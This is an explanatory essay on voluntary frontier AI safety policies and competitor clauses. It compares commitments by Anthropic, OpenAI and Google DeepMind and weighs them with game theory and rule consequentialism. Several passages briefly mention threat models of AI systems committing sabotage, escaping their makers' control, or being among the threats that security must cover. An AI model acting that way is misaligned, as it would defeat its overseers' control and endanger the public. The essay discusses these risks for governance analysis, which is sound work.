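# Voluntary AI safety standards and what they oblige a developer to do when rivals have not joined

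## Voluntary safety standards and the developers who have not joined

A voluntary AI safety standard is a set of precautions that an AI company has publicly said it will take without being required to. Companies began publishing such standards in 2023. Most of them concern severe dangers: AI systems that help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape their makers' control. Some developers have not adopted a standard, so a company that takes costly precautions may fall behind a rival that skips them. Both ethical and factual questions bear on what the careful company is then obliged to do and how far its rivals' conduct changes that obligation.

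### Who has joined, and who has not

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The group has no clear boundary, since firms such as Zhipu and Minimax in China and Mistral in France also train large general-purpose models.

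In July 2023 the Biden administration announced safety promises from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The promises included testing their models for dangerous uses, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how the test results would affect a decision to release a model. The policies that individual companies began to publish that September address this directly. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and rewrote it in February 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later.

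METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve published policies to compare for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is in neither group.

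Developers can fail to join in different ways. Zhipu promised a policy but had not produced one. DeepSeek, as far as these lists go, had promised nothing. xAI had a policy, but METR found no conditions in it for halting a model's development. Breaking a promise and never making one may both be bad behaviour, but for different reasons, and a competitor who cites either as an excuse should probably say which it means.

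### What a safety commitment contains

Most of the policies work the same way. The developer first describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. It then tests new models to see whether they have reached it. If one has, the developer applies safeguards, including limits on what users can get the model to do and security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

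OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR examined, has two such levels. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says a model at that level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

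METR's count shows that companies have adopted these elements unevenly. All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, eleven include security for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Stopping is the measure most likely to make a developer fall behind its rivals, which may explain why fewer companies promise it. All twelve policies also provide for their own revision, which complicates any claim that a developer has bound itself to a particular text.

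### Why no rule covers every developer

A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, though the passage METR quotes leaves each developer to describe its own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out commitments for the companies that sign it. Neither makes all developers everywhere take the same precautions.

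The main federal instrument in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its corporate signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

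Companies are now asking for legislation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a legislative outline on November 30 and argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complies. But critics object to the proposals for different reasons. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September to letting a few commercially aligned companies write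 the rules under a waiver from antitrust law.

Even a strong American statute would not cover developers in China. In the same article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the international coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in present conditions. She was judging feasibility, so one could agree with her and still think that a developer ought to slow down by itself.

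### The collective action problem

AI developers face a collective action problem, in which each party, acting on its own reasons, helps to produce a result that all of them would have preferred to avoid. Each developer might like everyone to slow down but fears doing so alone, because it would lose customers, investors and staff while its rivals' models remained just as dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally, and that the tools for slowing together do not exist yet.

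Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. In the strict form of that game, a developer does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Racing wins the market if the rival is careful, and keeps the developer from being left behind if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

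Much of what developers say in public fits a different game, which theorists call an assurance game. The two differ in how a developer ranks the outcomes:

| Outcome for developer A | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A races, its rival is careful | Best | Second |
| Both are careful | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| A is careful, its rival races | Worst | Worst |

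In the assurance game, A races only out of fear, so good evidence that its rival will be careful removes its reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, A will race despite this evidence unless something else, such as a fine or an expected reprisal, makes racing less attractive. Outside inspectors who only confirm that everyone is following the rules might therefore be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties. A company's statements are not enough to establish which game it is in, because a company that would race past a careful rival has an incentive to deny it.

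The problem is harder with more than two developers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), an account of the November proposals, reports Amodei's view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If he is right, a serious danger remains even when nearly every developer shows restraint, and the careful developers will have made sacrifices for only part of the safety they wanted.

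Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does not accept that going first is simply a loss, and describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for whichever company is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A limit on everyone's speed can also suit the leading company, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. This possible self-interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

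### Three terms and an example

The voluntary standard is the set of safety measures a developer has publicly said it will take without being required to. The full standard is the stricter set that every developer would have to take under a regime they had all joined. A partial regime is a set of safety standards that some frontier developers have adopted and others have not.

Amodei proposes a waiting period before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build the next one, so that AI systems do not improve their successors faster than people can check the results. He suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a shorter, voluntary wait of 14 days on its own.

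The full standard is much less definite than the voluntary one, because nobody has enacted it. Amodei's version has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, and a link between the pace of progress and the state of safeguards. According to Ya Libnan, OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Casar and Sanders want a ban. Anyone who claims that developers must already meet the full standard has to say which version they mean, or at least identify something common to all of them.

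A partial regime could still be large. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps: embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to alone; common standards among companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments. Even if the first two succeeded completely, the regime would be partial because companies in China would be outside it.

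Developers can also make a commitment depend on what their rivals do, through a passage called a competitor clause. A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if a stated condition holds, such as all rivals doing the same. Such conditions are easy to blur, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still think it undesirable if all the relevant parties joined. Someone who objects to pausing alone could still sign a conditional commitment to pause, unless they also object to pausing with everyone else.

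### Four questions

Suppose a developer has announced a 14-day wait, a rule covering everyone would require 60 days, and a rival doesn't wait at all. This raises four questions about the developer's position.

1. Does the voluntary standard bind the developer that adopted it? It may have good reason to regret the 14 days, and the question is whether it may drop them.
2. Does the full standard bind it already? If so, it ought to wait 60 days now, although no law says so and nobody else is doing it.
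3. Does meeting the voluntary standard excuse it from the full one? The developer might say that 14 days is its fair contribution until others make theirs.
4. When does a rival's conduct release it from either? The rival's new model may be merely profitable, or it may be dangerous in a way that the developer could counter only by moving faster.

These questions can be answered separately. One could hold that a company must keep its promise of 14 days because it gave its word, but owes nothing further until there is a law. Someone else could hold that the danger itself demands 60 days whatever the company promised, so keeping a promise of 14 excuses very little. Philosophers call it partial compliance when some of those to whom a moral requirement applies do not meet it. They disagree about whether the others must then "take up the slack" by doing more than their fair share.

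### What "bind" can mean

A standard binds a developer morally if it would be wrong to ignore it. It binds legally if a court or public authority can enforce it. It binds prudentially if ignoring it would hurt the developer, for example through bad publicity or staff leaving.

People confuse moral obligations with prudential ones, and the White House accord is a good example. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* correctly observes that the accord lacks the force of federal law and sets no penalties, but explains the phrase as meaning a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. Such pressure gives a company a prudential reason to comply. A company that could break the accord in secret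 would escape the pressure, but any moral duty to keep its word would remain.

One act can fail in all three ways. Wildeford notes that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a precaution that began as voluntary may come to have legal weight. The moral question does not depend on a court's ruling, however, and moral theories approach it differently.

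Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Here, a rule consequentialist would look for the rule about waiting that would do the most good if developers generally accepted it. This approach faces the ideal-world problem, the objection that rules chosen for a world where everyone follows them can be bad guides where some do not.

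Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. A contractualist compares the complaints that individuals could make against a principle, such as those of someone endangered by a hasty release and of an employee whose company fails because it waited.

Only moral argument of this sort can show that a duty exists. The text of a commitment can show what a developer promised, and the law can show what a court would enforce. Formal models, experiments and companies' past conduct can test the factual premises of the moral arguments. One such premise is Amodei's claim that other companies copy responsible practices. If it were false, a developer would lose one reason for going first but might still have to keep a promise it had already made.

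## What the published commitments say about competitors

A developer can word a promise to wait 14 days in several ways, and the wording matters once a rival refuses to wait. Most published clauses fall into four types.

| Type of commitment | How a developer might word it |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | We will wait 14 days. |
| Released if a rival defects | We will wait 14 days unless a competitor goes ahead without waiting. |
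| Triggered if rivals comply | We will wait 14 days once all our competitors do. |
| Aspirational | We aim to wait 14 days. |

A developer can promise to wait unless someone defects, or to wait once everyone complies. These similar promises impose different obligations when the developer can't tell what its rivals are doing, for example because one of them discloses nothing about its precautions. The first requires the developer to keep waiting until it has evidence of a defection, while the second requires it to wait only once it has evidence that everyone is complying.

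### Anthropic's two standards

Anthropic has changed how it treats competitors in its policy, and the policy's versions together contain all four types. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a table covering four capability thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists Anthropic's own plan and the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. The plan is a voluntary standard, and the industry measures are Anthropic's version of the full standard.

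| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
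| Carry out sabotage where people rely on them heavily | Publish its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe likelier |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

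Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do, but writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet the industry recommendations as well, though it won't guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for new weapons. For automated research, it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't by itself guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

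Anthropic cites the collective action problem as its reason. It argues that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument depends on two factual premises. The first is that a careful developer would lose its place at the frontier if it paused, and the second is that its place there does more for safety than the pause would. A developer has an obvious interest in believing the second premise, so it deserves more scrutiny than a short introduction to a policy can give it. The argument is also weaker against some pauses than others, since a company far ahead might lose very little ground by pausing briefly.

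The table also complicates the idea of a single full standard that might already bind everyone, because the recommended security depends partly on which developers have joined. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, but the exact requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so they may need stronger security while some capable developers remain outside than they would if everyone had joined.

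### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic deals with competitors directly in an appendix to the policy, which describes three scenarios and makes a promise for each.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | Promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
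| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does so |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

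Both promises of delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In the July revision, Anthropic explained that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The ability to help a novice build a biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise.

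The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead can also lapse before its safeguards are finished. If Anthropic had a nine-month lead and needed a year to finish them, it would have to delay at first, but this promise would end once it no longer believed its lead was significant. The promise therefore applies only while delay would do the least harm to Anthropic's competitive position.

The second scenario requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so the promise does not apply if even one is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and says it will then use its best judgment.

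Anthropic promises no delay in a close race against a developer that takes few precautions, or against one whose precautions it can't see. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as dropping a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. If anything, this reading of the appendix is too generous, because the promises of delay can fail to apply even when no rival has released anything.

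Anthropic may still choose to pause outside the three scenarios. The appendix in version 3.0, the February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), did not mention such pauses. In April, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit, and that version 3.1 made this clearer. In the July text, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it does not promise one. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

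### Going ahead on grounds of marginal risk

The current policy has another clause about competitors, outside the appendix. It concerns marginal risk, the risk that one developer's models add to what other developers' models already create. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and bases its decision to continue partly on its own small share of that risk, it has to add further information.

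Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

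These requirements cover disclosure and approval but set no upper limit on risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution to risk is small. Anthropic could therefore state in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and that the company is continuing anyway because others are doing the same. Whether that could be a good excuse is a question for moral theory.

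In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out part of this reasoning. Its first policy measured a model's danger against a baseline, such as what people could already find with a search engine. In a footnote, Anthropic (2023) excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

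### The earlier promises to pause

Anthropic's central promise in its first policy was to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if it became able to build more capable models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The October 2024 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Neither the promise to pause nor the 2024 commitment depended on what competitors were doing.

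Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, allowed the company to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if a model needed the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 and they weren't ready. If the interim measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw a deployed model or delete the weights of one it could not secure. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

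But both policies had exceptions. The 2023 exception was narrow. Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

The 2025 exit was much wider, because an ordinary commercial rival could trigger it, with no emergency or rogue state involved. Anthropic said in a footnote to the rules for changing the policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that lowering them would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest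 significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

People connected with Anthropic have described this history in conflicting ways. Anthropic says in the introduction to its current policy that the previous one committed it to acceptable levels of risk whether or not other developers did the same. That is true of the main rules but overlooks the 2025 footnote. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, says instead that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. That fits the footnote well but fits the 2023 emergency clause poorly, since a competitor could ignore every safety standard without making a global catastrophe imminent.

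The change in 2026 was substantial, although the earlier promise was not absolute and a limited one remains. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to provide the safeguards unless it revised the policy, and a dangerous rival could be a reason to revise it. Under version 3.4, it has no general duty to delay and promises to do so only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the joint commitments

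In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

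The OpenAI Charter's promise, which applies when OpenAI is behind, would fit well with Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead. If the follower stops competing, the leader can take its time over safety without losing its lead. The weakness is that OpenAI would have to judge whether its rival was careful enough, and would have to give up the race if it decided the rival was. The Charter's promise also does not cover a reckless leader.

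OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a High-capability system, but lets it adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

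OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which Anthropic could invoke when a rival was only about to cross a threshold and which set no minimum for the lowered safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the field. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and each developer would judge for itself whether it met that condition.

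The clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Three months later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pausing internal training or holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. A developer can hold back a model for that reason and still keep a clause that would let it lower the standards later.

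The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. The company identified some safeguards that do much less good unless the whole field applies them, and presented these as recommendations to the industry as a whole. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Because it said "might", Google DeepMind isn't clearly obliged to adopt the safeguards even if everyone else does. Anthropic's commitment in its second scenario is firmer, since the company promises to delay once the condition holds.

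The joint commitments contain no exceptions based on what competitors do. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made the Seoul promise, which is hard to reconcile with a company continuing because its rivals are worse. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may take into account the danger that other models already pose. But the promise would then depend on competitors, and someone reading only the joint text would not know that.

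| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy; the 2023 White House commitments; Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports |
| Released if a rival defects | Anthropic's 2025 footnote; OpenAI's 2025 adjustment clause |
| Triggered if rivals comply | Anthropic's second scenario; OpenAI's Charter, for a careful rival that is ahead; Google DeepMind's collective recommendations, loosely |
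| Aspirational | Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, where no scenario applies |

The scheme is imperfect. Anthropic's promise for when it leads depends on how capable its rivals are, not how careful they are. The third scenario requires only one competitor to have a better safeguard. A single document can also contain several types of commitment, so it is a mistake to ask whether a company's whole policy is conditional.

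### The developers' reasons

Companies also explain why they make such promises, and most of the reasons favour firm ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said one aim of the original had been to put pressure on its own staff. If a model can't launch without certain safeguards, people across the company have a reason to finish them. Anthropic says this worked and that, to meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

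Anthropic also meant its policy to set an example. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and it credits the policy with encouraging them. The timing is consistent with that, though both companies may have had other reasons.

Anthropic also hoped to make regulation easier to introduce, and it reports mixed results. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade others of the danger, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies have been inconclusive, and more powerful models are available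 by the time the studies finish.

Only the remaining reason, keeping a careful developer at the frontier, supports competitor clauses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This reason conflicts with the first, because employees who expect the company to launch anyway when a rival is close will feel less pressure to finish the safeguards.

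Anthropic pairs its policy with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal in October, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. This suggests that a public goal can motivate staff. It is weaker evidence that such a goal could replace a condition on launching, because Anthropic was somewhat confident from the start that it could succeed, and missing the goal would not by itself have stopped a release.

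Anthropic also considered keeping the old form of promise and defining the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, broadly agrees. It says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

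### What Anthropic means by "cannot"

Anthropic writes that it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide recommendations, and "cannot" could mean several things. Some precautions may be beyond a single company's ability. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but a company that can't secure a model may still be able to refrain from building it.

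Pausing is different because it is within a company's power. If Anthropic says that it cannot promise to pause, it presumably means that the promise would require too great a sacrifice, or would do more harm than good in some circumstances. Those may be good reasons, but the company needs to defend them, and leaving the promise out of its policy doesn't do that. If releasing a dangerous model would wrong the people it endangers, it would wrong them whether or not the developer had promised to hold it back.

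Writing "we commit" is evidence that a developer meant to bind itself, but does not prove it, because the developer may have reserved the right to revise the text on the same page. This is one reason people disagree about whether the 2026 rewrite broke a promise. The wording also cannot settle whether a developer was entitled to attach the conditions it did, or what it would owe the public if it had published nothing.

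## Rule consequentialism: rules chosen for a world where everyone complies

A rule consequentialist would judge a competitor clause by what would happen if AI developers generally had one. An act consequentialist thinks an act is wrong if the agent could have done something with better results. The two could disagree about a developer that has promised to wait 14 days before releasing its model and finds, on day 10, that releasing it early would do slightly more good than harm.

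Few act consequentialists want people to make that calculation every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons. People often lack the information, collecting it may take more effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially in their own favour. It may also be hard to trust someone who will break a promise whenever the calculation favours it. All four reasons seem to apply to a company deciding whether its own product is safe enough to sell, so an act consequentialist might well advise the developer to stick to its 14 days as a policy. But they would still think the early release right if it really did more good, while a rule consequentialist could think it wrong.

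Under rule consequentialism, it also matters less which developers volunteered. If the best rule for AI developers requires a 14-day wait, that rule binds DeepSeek as much as Anthropic, although only Anthropic has said it will try one. If it requires 60 days, a developer that promises 14 and waits 14 acts wrongly even though it keeps its promise. The promise matters only because the best set of rules presumably includes one about keeping promises.

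### The ideal-world problem

A rule's consequences depend on how many people accept it, so a rule consequentialist has to specify the share of people they imagine accepting it, called the acceptance level. In the simplest version this is 100%, so the best rules are those that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Some philosophers instead imagine everyone following the rules, which is slightly different because people sometimes break rules they accept.

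Derek Parfit uses pacifism as a counterexample to the simple version. *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (Podgorski 2018) explains that a rule against ever using violence would do extremely well if everyone accepted it, because there would be almost no violence. But the actual world contains violent people, and a strict pacifist can't defend anyone against them. The theory still requires pacifism, or at least permits it, even when it seems clear that one ought to protect the victim. *Solving the Ideal Worlds Problem* (Perl 2021) adds that even pacifists should reject this argument for their view, because it assumes away the actual violence that a defensible pacifism has to address.

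If every company and government accepted a rule against stealing model weights, no developer would need to guard them. But not everyone accepts such a rule today, and a developer that stopped guarding its weights might soon lose them. Imagining universal acceptance can therefore produce rules that are too lax, as well as rules that ask too much of a developer acting alone. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry avoid the first mistake because they tie the required security to the attackers who remain outside the regime.

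### Three developers and two standards

A small example with invented numbers helps compare the versions of the theory. Developers that accept a standard follow it, and the others take no precautions. The numbers are units of expected harm, so lower is better.

| Developers accepting the standard | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard | 100 | 110 | 90 | 10 |
| Voluntary standard | 100 | 85 | 65 | 50 |

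The full standard works very well when everyone adopts it. But a developer that adopts it alone loses its place at the frontier, as Anthropic fears would happen if it paused alone. Expected harm then rises to 110, higher than if nobody had taken any precautions. The voluntary standard is undemanding enough that developers that adopt it can keep up, and each additional adopter reduces the harm.

Someone who imagines universal acceptance looks only at the last column and picks the full standard, because its expected harm there is 10 rather than 50. This leads to the ideal-world problem when some developers don't comply. If two of the three refuse to adopt anything, the third would still have to adopt the full standard, which would raise expected harm from 100 to 110. The voluntary standard would have lowered it to 85.

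### Other levels of acceptance

Brad Hooker's remedy is to choose the rules that would have the greatest expected value if an overwhelming majority of each new generation, but not everyone, internalised them. Podgorski gives Hooker's figure as 90%, so the rules must also deal with the remaining 10%. With three developers, the only majority short of unanimity is two thirds, and at that level the voluntary standard does better, by 65 to 90.

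The result depends heavily on the acceptance rate assumed. If there were many developers, and harm changed evenly between the last two columns, the full standard would overtake the voluntary one at about 80% acceptance, so it would be better at Hooker's own figure of 90%. Podgorski mentions the complaint that any particular rate is arbitrary. This complaint is serious here because a developer could choose the rate that suited it.

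The outcome also depends on who stays out. In Podgorski's example, a rule requires the wealthiest 10% of people to give half their income to charity, and 90% of the population accepts it. The rule will do much less good if the 10% who reject it are the wealthy ones. Similarly, the 90 in the table could be an average over three cases, with 150 when the most capable developer refuses the full standard and 60 when either of the other two does. If the voluntary standard leads to 65 in each case, the full standard is better whenever the most capable developer has joined.

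Michael Ridge avoids picking one level by averaging over all of them:

- Full standard: (100 + 110 + 90 + 10) ÷ 4 = 77.5
- Voluntary standard: (100 + 85 + 65 + 50) ÷ 4 = 75

The voluntary standard wins narrowly. But a simple average gives as much weight to unanimity as to any other level, and unanimity may be much less likely. Kevin Tobia's alternative is to weight the levels by their probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one developer accepts, a 20% chance that two do and a 70% chance that all three do:

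- Full standard: 0.1 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 36
- Voluntary standard: 0.1 × 85 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.7 × 50 = 56.5

With these weights the full standard wins easily. If at least one developer is sure to accept, the full standard wins whenever the chance of unanimity is above about 38%. Given how many companies have no published policy, a 70% chance of unanimity looks far too optimistic. If the chance were 10%, with the remaining probability split evenly between one adopter and two, the voluntary standard would win by 72.5 to 91. A more careful calculation would also use different probabilities for the two standards, because developers are presumably less likely to accept the more expensive one.

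Holly Smith described, but didn't ultimately endorse, another version that judges each rule at whichever level of acceptance suits that rule best. She expected that level to be below 100% for most rules, because universal acceptance can take a lot of effort and resources to achieve. In this example both standards do best when all three developers accept them, so the full standard wins by 10 to 50. This version doesn't help a developer whose rivals refuse, because it again ignores what happens when only one developer joins.

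Parfit proposes following the rules that do best at every level of adoption. The voluntary standard does better with one or two adopters and the full standard does better with three, so his version of rule consequentialism selects neither.

These disagreements would matter in practice to a developer that had adopted the voluntary standard when its rivals had adopted none. On Hooker's version, as applied here, and on Ridge's, the developer is doing what it should and its rivals are not. On Smith's version, all three are acting wrongly, and the careful developer is still obliged to do the other 46 days as well as its 14.

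### A conditional rule

Another possible rule is to follow the full standard if all other developers do, and the voluntary one otherwise. Anthropic's promise to delay highly capable models when every relevant competitor has strong protections has roughly this form.

| Developers accepting the rule | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard | 100 | 110 | 90 | 10 |
| Voluntary standard | 100 | 85 | 65 | 50 |
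| Conditional rule | 100 | 85 | 65 | 10 |

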